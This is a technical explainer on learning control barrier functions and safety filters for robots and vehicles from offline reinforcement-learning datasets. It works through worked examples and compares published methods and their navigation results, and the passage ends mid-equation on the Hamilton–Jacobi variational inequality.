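# Learning barrier functions from offline reinforcement learning datasets without a known dynamics model

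## Barrier functions, safety filters and logged data

A barrier function is a tool from control theory for keeping a machine out of unsafe states, such as a car being outside its lane or a robot arm touching a person. It assigns a number to each state. Zero or more means the state is safe and suitable commands can keep the machine safe. A limit on how fast the number may fall stops it from dropping below zero. Engineers usually put the function in a safety filter, a small program between the controller and the motors that corrects any command that would break this limit.

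*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces barrier functions to Nagumo, who in the 1940s worked out when a moving system stays inside a given set. In the 2000s, researchers borrowed the word "barrier" from optimisation, where it means a penalty that keeps a search away from forbidden regions. The present form dates from the 2010s, and engineers have since applied it to cruise control, quadrotors and walking robots.

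The standard way to apply a barrier function requires the machine's equations of motion. Often these equations are unknown, and only a log of the machine's past behaviour is available. Learning a barrier function from such a log combines control theory with offline reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a controller uses a fixed record of past behaviour, with no new trials, to learn how to earn reward.

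### States, actions and safe sets

The state x is the list of numbers that describes the machine at one moment, and the action u is the list of numbers the controller can set. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small vehicle on a race track as its running example. The vehicle's state has five entries (two for position, then heading, speed and turn rate), and its action has two, linear and angular acceleration, each with a limit.

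The dynamics are the rule that turns state and action into motion. Most work on barrier functions assumes that they are control-affine:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

Here f(x) is the drift, the change in state when the action is zero, and g(x) is a matrix that converts the action into a change in state. In the race-track vehicle, f moves the position forward at the current speed and heading, and g applies the two accelerations to speed and turn rate. "Affine" means that at any fixed state, the change in state is a constant plus a linear function of u, which makes the filter below quick to compute.

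The unsafe set contains the states the machine must never enter. A safety margin function l describes this set, with l(x) negative exactly when the state x currently violates the constraint. The function is usually a distance, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.

A state can satisfy the constraint l ≥ 0 now and still make a later violation unavoidable. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle driving towards an obstacle too fast to stop. A car that can brake at no more than 1 m/s² needs v²/2 metres to stop from speed v. At 2 m from a wall, it can stop in time only if its speed is at most 2 m/s. At 3 m/s it needs 4.5 m, so a crash is already certain even though the margin is still 2 m.

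The sets that matter are therefore the ones a machine can stay in. A set is forward invariant under a controller if the system, once inside, never leaves. The viable set is the largest set of states from which some sequence of actions avoids violation for ever; in the braking example it is every combination of distance and speed with d ≥ v²/2. There is a formula for it. From a starting state, take the smallest value of l along the whole future trajectory, and choose the actions that make this worst moment as good as possible:

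V(x) = max over action sequences of [ min over future time of l(x(t)) ]

The viable set consists of the states where V is at least zero. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of optimal control, computes V by solving a partial differential equation, but the computation required grows steeply with the number of state variables. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) explains that barrier functions avoid some of this computation by accepting a set that may be smaller than the viable set.

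### The barrier condition

Call the barrier function B. Its non-negative region is the candidate safe set, and this region has to lie outside the unsafe set. In continuous time B must also satisfy the barrier condition. At every state there must be some permitted action u with

∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + κ(B(x)) ≥ 0

The gradient ∇B points in the direction in which B rises fastest. Its dot product with f + gu is the rate at which B changes when the machine takes action u, so the condition requires dB/dt ≥ −κ(B). κ can be any strictly increasing function with κ(0) = 0. The simplest choice is κ(B) = kB with k > 0.

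Why does this keep B from going negative? At the edge of the safe set B is zero, κ(B) is zero too, and the condition becomes dB/dt ≥ 0: the state may slide along the edge or turn back, and it may not cross. That much is Nagumo's result. Away from the edge B may fall, but ever more slowly as it gets small. With κ(B) = kB the condition reads dB/dt ≥ −kB. Multiplying by e^(kt) shows that e^(kt)B never decreases, and so

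B(t) ≥ B(0) e^(−kt)

A score that starts positive can decay towards zero for ever without reaching it.

Earlier versions of the theory required dB/dt ≥ 0 everywhere. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, rejected this as too restrictive in the interior, since the machine could never move closer to danger. The 2019 overview by Ames and colleagues states that if any controller can keep a closed and bounded set invariant, then the function describing that set satisfies the looser condition there for some κ, as long as its gradient does not vanish on the boundary. Outside the set, where B is negative, the condition forces B to rise, which steers the machine back if noise or a modelling error has pushed it out of the set.

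The requirement that some permitted action exists excludes some obvious choices of B. In the braking car example, suppose the action u is now an acceleration towards the wall between −1 and 1 m/s². If B = d, the plain distance, then dB/dt = −v whatever the car does with its brakes at that instant, so the controller cannot affect it. Most safety constraints on robots have this problem, which control theorists describe as having a relative degree above one. Choosing B = d − v²/2 fixes it. Its rate of change is −v − vu, which is exactly zero under full braking (u = −1), so the condition can be met at every state in the safe region. That region is also the whole viable set. Finding such a function for a car on a straight line takes only school physics, but nobody can simply write one down for a legged robot with bounded motors, which is why people want to learn it.

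Computers act at intervals, and logs record intervals too, so a second version of the condition matters as much as the first. Write x′ for the state one step after x. The discrete-time barrier condition, as Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, state it, requires an action with

B(x′) ≥ (1 − η) B(x), where η is above 0 and at most 1

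If B(x) is non-negative, the condition B(x′) ≥ (1 − η)B(x) makes B(x′) non-negative too. Applying it over t steps gives B(x_t) ≥ (1 − η)^t B(x₀), the discrete-time version of the exponential bound. According to *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025), at η = 1 the condition only checks that the next state is still in the safe set, while a value near 0 keeps the margin almost constant and makes the filter intervene early. At either setting, the condition does not constrain the state between time steps.

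### The safety index

Engineers designed energy functions by hand before anyone trained neural networks to represent them. One family of these functions, the safety index, appears throughout the literature on learning from data. For a safety index φ, φ ≤ 0 means a state is safe. This is the opposite sign convention to B, so B = −φ converts it. The designer starts from the raw constraint, which for collision avoidance is φ₀ = d_min − d, the required distance minus the actual one. The designer then adds multiples of successive time derivatives of φ₀ until the action appears in the rate of change of φ.

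With one derivative, and in the sign used here, the index is

B = (d − d_min) + k · (rate of change of d)

so that approaching an obstacle costs points. With d_min = 0.5 m and k = 1 s, a robot 2 m from a wall and closing at 1 m/s scores 0.5, and the same robot closing at 2 m/s scores −0.5, although it stands in the same place. The cruise-control barrier of Ames and colleagues has the same shape: distance to the car ahead minus a fixed number of seconds times one's own speed.

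The index comes with a decrease condition. In discrete time, Zhao and colleagues allow the actions for which φ(x′) ≤ max(φ(x) − η, 0), or equivalently B(x′) ≥ min(B(x) + η, 0), where η is now a fixed amount per step and not a fraction. A safe state only has to stay safe, while in an unsafe state B has to rise by at least η per step until it reaches zero. The controller therefore does not intervene until the state is unsafe or about to become so, and then it intervenes strongly. *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions* (Wei and Liu, 2019) compared this rule, the safe set algorithm, with the barrier condition on several simulated robots that shared space with a moving human. The barrier rule intervened more often and more gently. The safe set algorithm got more work done when the energy function was designed leniently, and the barrier rule did when it was designed strictly.

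A designer who builds a barrier function by hand must choose the weights on the derivatives so that some action always satisfies the decrease condition. This is easy to guarantee only when actions have no limits. Real motors have limits, so the choice requires care and knowledge of how the machine moves.

### The safety filter

Suppose some controller, which may be a neural network trained purely for reward, proposes an action u_ref. The safety filter replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies the barrier condition:

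minimise ‖u − u_ref‖² over permitted u, subject to ∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + κ(B(x)) ≥ 0

At a given state x, u is the only unknown in the constraint, and it enters linearly. The problem is therefore a quadratic program (a squared objective with linear constraints), which a small computer can solve many times a second. If u has no limits, the solution has a formula. Let s be the constraint's left-hand side at u_ref, and let b = ∇B(x) · g(x). If s is zero or more, the filter returns u_ref unchanged. Otherwise it returns u_ref − s·b/‖b‖², the closest action to u_ref that brings the left-hand side up to zero.

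Take a robot 2 m from a wall whose speed towards the wall the controller sets directly. The state is the distance d, the action u is the speed, and the distance shrinks at rate u. Let B = d and κ(B) = d. The gradient of B is 1, so the constraint reads

−u + d ≥ 0

or u ≤ 2 m/s. The controller proposes 3 m/s. The left-hand side is then −1, so the filter steps in and returns 2 m/s. Had the proposal been 1.5 m/s, the filter would have left it alone. If the controller goes on asking for 3 m/s, the robot slows as it approaches: it is 0.74 m from the wall after one second and 0.10 m after three, and it never arrives. A bolder choice, κ(B) = 2d, would have allowed 4 m/s at the start and let the 3 m/s through.

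With a time step of 0.1 s, the same robot's distance to the wall updates as d′ = d − 0.1u, and the discrete condition gives u ≤ 20η. The limit is again 2 m/s at η = 0.1 and rises to 20 m/s at η = 1, a speed that puts the robot exactly at the wall one step later.

This calculation used the equations of motion only once, in the statement that the distance shrinks at rate u (f = 0 and g = −1). The filter needed that statement to turn "B may fall by at most 2 per second" into "drive at 2 m/s or less". When B is learned, differentiating the network gives its gradient but not f and g, which must come from another source. An error in either changes the permitted speed even when B is perfect.

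Motor limits and discrete time also complicate real filters. If the motors have limits, there may be no permitted action that meets the constraint, and the program then has no solution. Kushwaha and Biron add a slack variable, a penalised allowance for breaking the constraint, so that the solver always returns an action. They treat a large slack as a warning, not as a certificate of safety. In discrete time, the constraint contains B(x′), and x′ depends on u, so the constraint is no longer linear in u unless B and the dynamics are both simple. *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems* (Agrawal and Sreenath, 2017) shows that the filter then becomes a nonlinear program, which is slower to solve and may have several local solutions.

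A safety filter built on the reachability value V can work without optimisation. It can leave the controller alone until the state reaches the edge of the viable set, then switch to the action that best restores V. Wang and colleagues point out that this interferes least in principle but can make the machine jerk back and forth when the controller keeps pushing it towards the edge.

### What a log contains

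An offline dataset is a collection of transitions. Each one records a state, the action taken, the next state, the reward and a safety cost, which is typically 1 if the step violated the constraint and 0 otherwise. Methods that limit the expected total cost train on this safety cost. Barrier methods use it, or the margin l, to tell safe states from unsafe ones. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the actions, such as a human driver, an old controller, a half-trained network or a mixture of these. The learner does not need access to its code.

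Barrier functions can be learned from logs without a dynamics model because each logged transition already includes the next state x′. Given any candidate B, the discrete condition B(x′) ≥ (1 − η)B(x) can therefore be checked on a transition without knowing f or g. If the inequality holds, a suitable action exists at that state, namely the logged one, assuming the machine responds the same way each time. If it fails, little follows, because another action might have satisfied it and the log does not contain the next state for that action.

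A trained network cannot be relied on to fill in the missing actions. It returns a number for any input, but its training constrains that number only near the training data. States and actions that the dataset does not cover are called out-of-distribution, and a barrier function is unusually exposed to them because of how it is used.

Searching for the best action can make a safety filter approve unsafe ones, because taking the maximum over learned scores tends to select an overestimate. Suppose twenty candidate actions all lead to unsafe states with a true score of −0.1, and the learned scores scatter independently around that value by about 0.3. The largest of the twenty is almost certainly positive, so the filter approves an unsafe action. In *V-OCBF*, Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) first avoid this problem by using only the logged action in each transition. They note that the result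 then measures how safe the behaviour policy was, not how safe a better controller could be. If the logged driver often hit the wall from 2 m away, 2 m counts as dangerous, even if the vehicle could easily have stopped.

A safety filter alters the controller's actions by design, so the trajectories at deployment differ from those in the training set (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025, *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*). When new trials are allowed, the standard remedy is to run the filter, label the states it reaches, retrain, and repeat until the training states match the ones the filter encounters. Probabilistic guarantees for the learned filter usually depend on that match. This loop is unavailable with a fixed log, and running a half-trained filter on a real machine to collect more data may cause the kind of accident the filter is meant to prevent.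 Tabbara and Sibai conclude that an offline filter has to keep the system away from unfamiliar states as well as unsafe ones.

### Three meanings of "without a known model"

Researchers use "model-free", "unknown dynamics" and "no access to the dynamics" to describe at least three situations, in which methods need very different things.

In the mildest case, the dynamics equations are not given, but the method learns its own from data. Tabbara and Sibai train two networks on the logged transitions to approximate f and g, then use both networks to train B and to run the filter. Kushwaha and Biron call their filter "model-based but data-driven", which is a more accurate label. The quadratic program is unchanged except that its constraint uses estimated values.

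A stronger claim is that training uses no model. Tayal and colleagues learn B from only the margin l and the recorded next states, so neither f nor g appears in the training target. At deployment, however, their filter is the quadratic program above, which needs ∇B · f and ∇B · g at the current state. In the wall example, this means learning B = d from logs but still needing to know that g = −1 to get the 2 m/s limit. Readers who see "model-free" in the abstract of such a paper should check where the filter gets f and g.

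In the strongest sense of "without a known dynamics model", no model appears anywhere. The learned function must then score a state and an action together, so that the filter can compare actions without predicting how the machine moves. Ordinary model-free reinforcement learning works the same way, with an action-value function in place of a barrier. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists little more than a reward and a definition of states and actions as requirements for model-free reinforcement learning, and describes its guarantees during operation as "none intrinsic".

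Zhao and colleagues call their safe set method model-free, but in a different sense from the last case. The method needs no formula for the dynamics, only a black box, such as a simulator, that returns the next state for any state and action. A log cannot serve as that black box because, at a recorded state, it holds only the outcome of the action the behaviour policy took, and perhaps of one or two others. Zhao and colleagues also accept a neural network trained on data as the black box, but if the network is fitted to a log, the method depends on a learned dynamics model and that model's errors can affect the result.

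## Learning a dynamics model first and training the barrier on it

The most direct way to supply the missing f and g is to estimate them from the logged data. The barrier condition is an inequality that depends on the dynamics, so an engineer with a dynamics model can apply the theory unchanged, training B to satisfy the condition and then using the same model in the safety filter.

A log holds only one outcome for most recorded states, but the control-affine form lets a few outcomes determine the rest. At a fixed state, the change in state is a straight-line function of the action, so when the action has one dimension, two different actions determine the line. If the robot in the wall example drove at 0.5 m/s in one record and at 1 m/s in another, from about the same place, a line fitted to those records correctly predicts the outcome at 3 m/s, even though the log has no record at that speed.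 With m action dimensions, m + 1 suitably different actions near a state are enough, but the log will not contain them if the behaviour policy always took the same action there.

The model also has a fixed training target, the recorded next state, so engineers can test it on held-out transitions before training any barrier. The model does not depend on the constraint either, so if the obstacle moves, only B needs retraining.

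### Expert demonstrations with known dynamics

In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2020), Robey, Hu and colleagues worked out the conditions under which a barrier fitted to data is provably valid. They assume that f and g are known and that the log contains only safe trajectories from an expert, such as a human driver. They draw a small ball around each recorded state, and the union of these balls, D, is the region the barrier will cover. They then sample artificial points from a thin layer around D.

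B must then exceed a positive margin at the expert's states and lie below a negative margin at the artificial points. It must also satisfy the barrier condition, with a margin, at each expert state under the action the expert took.

The proof uses the Lipschitz constant of B, which limits how fast B can change with distance. Suppose B changes by at most 2 per unit of distance and is −0.3 or lower at every artificial point. B is then negative anywhere less than 0.15 from such a point, so it is negative throughout the layer if the points are spaced closely enough that every place in the layer is within that distance of one. The same reasoning extends the barrier condition from the expert's states to their neighbours, because f, g and the gradient of B also change gradually. A function that passes every check is a valid barrier function on D, and its safe set lies inside D.

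The inequalities can conflict. With margins of 0.3 on both sides and a slope limit of 2, B needs a distance of at least 0.3 to rise from −0.3 to 0.3, and some expert states are closer to the layer than that. Robey and colleagues drop the positive margin for those states, which can shrink the safe set.

The larger problem is the amount of data needed. Covering a unit cube so that every point is within 0.15 of an expert state, measured by the largest coordinate difference, takes 16 states in two dimensions and about four million in eleven. Sparse demonstrations produce a small D, and a gap in the middle looks like a boundary, so the layer puts artificial unsafe points there. Robey and colleagues propose an extension that leaves those points out.

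Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023) add in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* that this approach cannot take camera images as input and that its way of finding the edge of the data does not scale to large datasets. They also write that Sablas, a 2022 method for black-box systems by Qin, Sun and Fan, assumes the designer already knows a safe set in which some controller can keep the system, and that it imposes the barrier condition for a single policy. Someone with only logged data usually has neither the system's equations nor that set.

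### In-distribution barrier functions

Castañeda and colleagues start from images, actions and demonstrations that are all safe. By "safe" they mean that failure is not already certain from any recorded state, so every recorded state is in the viable set.

An encoder network turns each 64 × 64 image, together with the previous state and action, into a latent state, a short list of numbers that serves as the state x. A decoder turns the latent state back into an image, and two more networks approximate f and g. Training rolls the model forward several steps from a recorded start, using the recorded actions, and penalises errors in the predicted latent states, in the images decoded from them, and in the reconstruction of each original image. Since the model is control-affine by construction, the safety filter remains a quadratic program. Running the networks and solving the program together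 take less than 5 ms per step.

A log of safe demonstrations gives B nothing to reject. A function equal to 1 everywhere would score every recorded state as safe and satisfy the barrier condition too. Castañeda and colleagues therefore manufacture negative examples in three steps:

1. They fit a behaviour-cloning model, a network that imitates the behaviour policy and gives a probability density over actions at each state.
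2. At each recorded state they draw random actions and keep those whose density falls below a threshold.
3. They use the learned dynamics to predict where each of these actions would take the system in one time step, and label the predicted state unsafe.

They predict only one step ahead so that the negative examples stay close to the data, where the boundary has to go.

B is then trained with three penalties. Here [z]⁺ equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise, and each ε is a small positive margin.

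- At recorded states: [ε − B(x)]⁺
- At manufactured states: [ε + B(x)]⁺
- At recorded state–action pairs: [ε − ∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) − κ(B(x))]⁺

The last penalty imposes the barrier condition on every logged action. Castañeda and colleagues chose this instead of imposing the condition for one policy so that the filter would permit as many actions as the data support.

This method labels actions unsafe if they are rarely demonstrated. It does not check whether a rare action is dangerous, so a harmless one gets the same label as one that leads to a crash.

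The method did well in the paper's own simulations. In the first, a round robot moved about a 10 × 10 m room with a 4 × 4 m obstacle in the middle, and the filter's only input was a top-down image. The offline dataset contained 5,000 collision-free, two-second trajectories generated with random actions. A controller that headed straight for its goal spent 46.7% of the time in collision or outside the room without the filter, and 0.28% with it.

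The second simulation was a car in a corridor with four right-angle turns, observed through the car's camera. Its dataset was much smaller, with 450 human-driven trajectories of five seconds each. A controller that only drove straight ahead spent 81% of the time in contact with a wall, and the filter cut this to 1.56%.

Castañeda and colleagues also compared their filter with one that used the behaviour-cloning density directly, choosing the nearest action whose density was above a threshold. At its strictest setting, the density filter reached 2.48% in the room and 8.78% in the corridor, and it altered the controller's commands much more than their filter did. The comparison somewhat favours the barrier, because the density filter passed the original command through whenever none of 200 sampled actions met the threshold. It could therefore stop filtering in unfamiliar states, where the cloned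 model may give every action a low density. It also evaluates only the current action, whereas the barrier condition is meant to account for whether the system can stay in familiar states later.

Neither result comes with a guarantee, because the penalties apply only at a finite set of training points. Castañeda and colleagues say that solving the filter's quadratic program does not ensure that the system stays in distribution.

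### Conservative Control Barrier Functions

Many logs contain both failures and successes. Tabbara and Sibai's Conservative Control Barrier Functions use both, and lower the scores of unfamiliar states without labelling those states unsafe.

Tabbara and Sibai's dynamics model predicts one step, x′ = x + (f(x) + g(x)u)Δt, where Δt is the time step. For images, they train an autoencoder alongside f and g to compress each picture into a latent state of four numbers. The encoder learns only from the decoder's reconstruction error. They hold the encoder fixed when they update the dynamics networks, so that the latent space stays stable.

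The barrier's training loss has six terms, each with its own weight. Let s(x, u) be the left-hand side of the barrier condition, as in the filter example, but computed with the learned f and g and with κ(B) = kB. Each ε has its own value.

| Term | Computed on | Penalty | Use of the learned dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | States labelled safe | [ε − B(x)]⁺ | None |
| Unsafe | States labelled unsafe | [ε + B(x)]⁺ | None |
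| Ascent | Transitions that end in a safe state | [ε − s(x, u)]⁺ | At the logged action |
| Descent | Transitions that end in an unsafe state | [ε + s(x, u)]⁺ | At the logged action |
| Smoothness | All transitions | Size of B(x′) − B(x) | None |
| Conservative | States labelled safe | Soft maximum of B over predicted next states | At random actions |

The safe and unsafe terms fix the sign of B. The ascent term makes logged actions that ended safely satisfy the barrier condition, so that the filter will allow them. The descent term is meant to make actions that ended in an unsafe state violate the condition, so that the filter will block them. The smoothness term, which Tabbara and Sibai added to the usual terms, discourages large jumps in B between consecutive states. As a baseline, they use a network trained without the conservative term, which they call a neural control barrier function.

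### The conservative penalty

The conservative term adapts an idea from *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A Q-function estimates the total future reward after taking a given action in a given state. These estimates can be too high for actions missing from the dataset, so conservative Q-learning adds a penalty that lowers the estimates at sampled actions. Under certain conditions, the learned Q-function is then a lower bound on the true one. A variant also raises the estimates at actions in the dataset, which gives a tighter bound on a policy's expected value.

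B takes only a state as input, so Tabbara and Sibai cannot lower the score of an action directly. They lower the score of the state that the action leads to, and they need the learned dynamics to find that state. At each safe state x they sample actions v uniformly from the permitted range, predict the next state x′_v for each, and minimise

τ ln Σ_v exp(B(x′_v)/τ)

This is a smooth version of the maximum, and a lower temperature τ brings it closer to the true maximum. Suppose three sampled actions lead to states with scores 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4. With τ = 0.7, the value Tabbara and Sibai used in both navigation tasks, the penalty pushes down on the three scores in the proportions 52%, 34% and 14%. With τ = 0.1, the proportions would be 95%, 5% and almost 0%. In both cases the highest score is pushed down most, which counters the filter's tendency to pick actions with overestimated scores.

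The proportions add up to one, so each safe state contributes the same total downward push on the scores, set by the weight of the penalty. The safe term pushes scores up only at recorded safe states that score below the margin. The scores of recorded safe states should therefore settle near a positive value while those of their unvisited neighbours fall. How far the neighbours' scores fall depends on how sharply the network can separate nearby states.

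Tabbara and Sibai borrowed the penalty from conservative Q-learning with one change. The version they started from would subtract B(x′), the score of the logged next state, from the soft maximum. An optimiser can shrink that difference by lowering the soft maximum or by raising B(x′), and they wanted only the first. They therefore "detach" B(x′), so the training software treats it as a constant and the subtraction has no effect on training. They want the other terms, which encode what a barrier function is, to determine the scores of recorded states. Raising B(x′) could also work directly against the unsafe term, because a safe state in the log may have an unsafe successor.

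Detaching made no visible difference in the 2D navigation task. In the image-based task, collisions occurred in 46.7% of episodes on average when the barrier was trained without detaching, and in 1.3% with detaching.

The conservative term is the only one of the six that uses the dynamics model at actions the log does not contain. If the model predicts the wrong next state, the penalty lowers B at a state the machine would not have reached and may leave B too high at the state it would have reached. Tabbara and Sibai assume that the model is accurate on the training distribution, but random actions can easily fall outside it. The filter also uses f and g at deployment, at whatever actions it considers, so the same error can do harm in both training and deployment.

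### The revised version

The September 2025 revision of *Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025), posted four months after the original, makes several changes that affect the method, including a stricter definition of a safe state. The first version took the division into safe and unsafe states as given. In the revision, a state is safe if it belongs to a set that contains no failures and that some controller can keep the system inside. A car that has not crashed but can no longer stop in time to avoid a crash is therefore unsafe. A user with domain knowledge supplies these labels for at least some states.

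The revision also applies the descent term only to transitions from a safe state to an unsafe one, whereas the first version applied it to every transition that ended in an unsafe state. A robot that is too close to an obstacle and backing away may still be in the unsafe region one step later, even though B is rising, as the barrier condition requires outside the safe set. The original term would have trained the filter to reject that action. A crossing from safe to unsafe always violates the discrete-time condition, because B goes from positive to negative.

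The set of actions in the conservative penalty now explicitly includes the logged action. The text of the first version included it, but the formula listed only the random samples. Because the logged action is included, the penalty also lowers the barrier's value at the logged next state, and the safe and ascent terms have to counteract this.

The revision also justifies the penalty differently. The first version presented it as the conservative Q-learning loss with one part detached. The revision starts from the variant that only lowers estimates and lets the sampling distribution concentrate on the actions with the highest estimates, with a regularization term that discourages moving away from uniform sampling. This gives the soft maximum with τ = 1, so the justification for the penalty's form does not depend on a software setting.

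The lower bound from conservative Q-learning does not carry over to barrier functions, though. The theorem applies to a function that repeated updates drive towards the true value of a policy. The barrier losses contain no such updates, and a barrier function has no single true value to bound, since many functions can be valid for the same safe set. The penalty is a sensible way to discourage overestimates, but Tabbara and Sibai acknowledge in the first version that they have no formal guarantee of safety.

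The revised abstract also makes a weaker claim than the original, describing a filter that discourages the system from reaching unfamiliar states rather than one that prevents it from doing so.

### Navigation experiments

The first version tested the method on two navigation tasks. In the 2D task, an agent whose velocity the controller sets directly had to reach a goal without touching a circular obstacle. Tabbara and Sibai generated 2,000 trajectories with a simple goal-seeking controller and a hand-made barrier filter. They increased the obstacle radius from 0.01 to 5 during data collection, which produced a mixture of safe and unsafe trajectories. They labeled states at least 3 units outside the obstacle as safe and states inside it as unsafe, and left the states in between out of training. The image-based task used the same setting, but with 3,000 trajectories and a top-down image instead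 of the agent's position.

They put each barrier in a filter around three controllers: the goal-seeking controller, one cloned from all the data, and one cloned from only the safe trajectories. The table gives the percentage of episodes that reached the goal, then the percentage with at least one collision. Each 2D result is an average over 500 runs, and each image-based result is an average over 50. The "plain" barrier omits the conservative term.

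| Task and controller | No filter | Plain barrier | Conservative barrier | In-distribution barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, goal-seeking | Not reported | 91.6 / 0 | 91.0 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| 2D, cloned from all data | 96.2 / 21.8 | 95.2 / 0 | 95.4 / 0 | 9.6 / 3.4 |
| 2D, cloned from safe data | 93.6 / 6.4 | 93.8 / 0 | 92.8 / 0 | 7.8 / 0 |
| Images, goal-seeking | Not reported | 34 / 20 | 58 / 4 | 94 / 80 |
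| Images, cloned from all data | 98 / 36 | 68 / 6 | 86 / 0 | 96 / 14 |
| Images, cloned from safe data | 92 / 22 | 78 / 16 | 94 / 0 | 98 / 10 |

In 2D, the conservative penalty made no measurable difference. Both barriers trained with real unsafe states eliminated collisions and reduced success only slightly. It did help on the image-based task, where the plain barrier collided in 21 of 150 episodes and the conservative one in 2. The conservative barrier also reached the goal more often than the plain one with all three controllers. It averaged 90% success with the two cloned controllers, a fairly small drop from 95% without a filter, but only 58% with the goal-seeking controller.

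In the image-based task, the in-distribution barrier reached the goal in 96% of episodes on average and the conservative one in 79.3%. This contradicts the paper's claim that the conservative barrier did better on success as well as collisions. Much of the in-distribution barrier's success was not useful, however, because an episode could count as both a success and a collision. With the goal-seeking controller, at least 74% of its episodes must have included both.

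No experiment in the paper uses all six terms. The 2D task omits the descent and smoothness terms, the image-based task omits smoothness, and the two simulated locomotion tasks, where the conservative barrier also lowered average safety cost, omit descent. The paper never measures the descent term's effect separately. The 2D evaluation solved for the filtered action without the speed limit, then rescaled the result to a speed of 3. The published formula also rescales slower commands, which speeds them up after filtering.

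### Why the in-distribution barrier failed in 2D

In the 2D task, the in-distribution barrier almost never let the agent reach the goal, and with the goal-seeking controller every episode ended in a collision. Tabbara and Sibai attribute these failures to the manufactured negative examples. The trajectories in the 2D log lie close together, so a rare action at one recorded state often leads to a state that another trajectory visited. That state then gets a safe label from the log and an unsafe label from the sampling procedure.

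This is plausible because the log could contain up to 400,000 states, and the agent moves at most 0.3 units along either axis in one 0.1 s step at its top speed of 3. Tabbara and Sibai argue that the recorded images in the image-based task are further apart, so the sampled states overlap less with other trajectories. The in-distribution barrier did better there. When filtering the controller cloned from safe data, it had fewer collisions than the plain barrier (10% against 16%), but it had more with the other two controllers.

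The proof by Robey and colleagues requires dense demonstrations, but these can break the sampling step in the in-distribution method. The conservative penalty better tolerates overlap between sampled states and recorded safe ones because it sets no target below zero. If a sampled state is close to a recorded safe one, the safe term can keep its score high.

With a high density threshold, such as 0.1, Tabbara and Sibai often had to retune the other weights to stop the in-distribution barrier from giving every state the same score. The conservative barrier separated safe from unsafe states at every penalty weight they tried, but they still had to tune that weight and the temperature to get low scores on unfamiliar states.

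Castañeda and colleagues' own results look far better, partly because they report the share of time spent in collision, while Tabbara and Sibai report the share of episodes with any collision. A brief collision therefore counts much more in the second measure. The room data also differ, since Castañeda and colleagues used random actions in short, collision-free runs, while Tabbara and Sibai used a goal-seeking controller. The 2D failure is strong evidence that the in-distribution method can fail on a simple problem, but weaker evidence of how it would perform on the kind of data it was designed for.

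The choice of controller affected every filter in the image-based task. Tabbara and Sibai explain that a formally unverified learned barrier will violate the barrier condition at some states and actions, and that the controller determines which of these the filter encounters. A cloned controller mostly proposes actions like those in the log, where B and the dynamics model are most reliable. The goal-seeking controller proposes actions that head toward the goal, whether or not the log contains similar ones, and all three barriers had their highest collision rates with it.

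*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop et al., 2026) finds a related problem in filters that learn a reachability value on latent dynamics. Reachability filters usually switch abruptly. A smooth barrier filter would avoid this, but it needs accurate values for the task controller's actions, and current training methods give inaccurate values for those actions.

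## Learning the barrier from transitions and using a model only to filter actions

Tabbara and Sibai need a dynamics model during training because their penalty applies to next states that the log does not contain. For logged actions, the recorded next state replaces a model's prediction, and it includes the effects of friction, delays and anything else an engineer would have left out of the equations. The barrier network can then be trained by temporal-difference learning, which scores the next state with the current network and moves the previous state's score towards a value that agrees with it.

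Used this way, the barrier requires only transitions. Wang and colleagues point out that a simulator or a physical machine can provide these without an explicit model of the dynamics or the assumption that they are control-affine. The control-affine form is needed only when a quadratic program filters actions.

### A penalty on recorded trajectories

In *Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning through Neural Barrier Certificate*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained a barrier function (also called a barrier certificate) while the controller was still learning by trial and error. They minimised violations of the barrier properties on transitions that the current controller collected, using the difference between the scores of consecutive states in place of the gradient multiplied by the dynamics.

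With the discrete-time condition from earlier, a one-step penalty would be

[(1 − η)B(x) − B(x′)]⁺

This depends heavily on B(x′), which early in training is little better than a guess. If a crash happens twenty steps after x, the penalty first corrects the state just before the crash, and the correction then has to travel back one transition at a time. Yang and colleagues therefore extend the condition to several steps. Since the discrete condition compounds over n steps, a penalty of the form

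[(1 − η)^n B(x_0) − B(x_n)]⁺

connects two states n steps apart, and a crash inside the window affects the score at its start directly. The cost is variance. What happens over twenty steps depends on every disturbance and every choice of action along the way, so the same starting state can produce very different penalties. Yang and colleagues report that their multi-step loss balances this variance against the bias of the one-step version and improves both safety and reward. Their controllers came close to zero violations in classic control problems, robot collision avoidance and simulated driving.

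Two parts of the method do not carry over to a fixed log. First, the barrier describes the controller that collected the data, and online training repeatedly improves that controller and collects new data with it, which a fixed log does not allow. Second, the controller's update uses an importance weight, the probability that the new controller gives to a recorded action divided by the probability that the old one gave it. The old controller's probabilities are available in online training, but a log may come from a human driver, whose probabilities somebody would have to estimate. Errors in the ratios multiply over a window, so a ratio that is 20% too high at each of ten steps makes the product about six times too high.

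### From the Hamilton–Jacobi inequality to a recursion

The offline method of Tayal and colleagues, V-OCBF (value-guided offline control barrier functions), trains B towards the solution of an equation. The starting point is reachability's value function, the worst future margin under the best actions. It solves the Hamilton–Jacobi variational inequality, which in the form that Tayal and colleagues use is

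min{ max over u of ∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u), l(x) − B(x) } = 0

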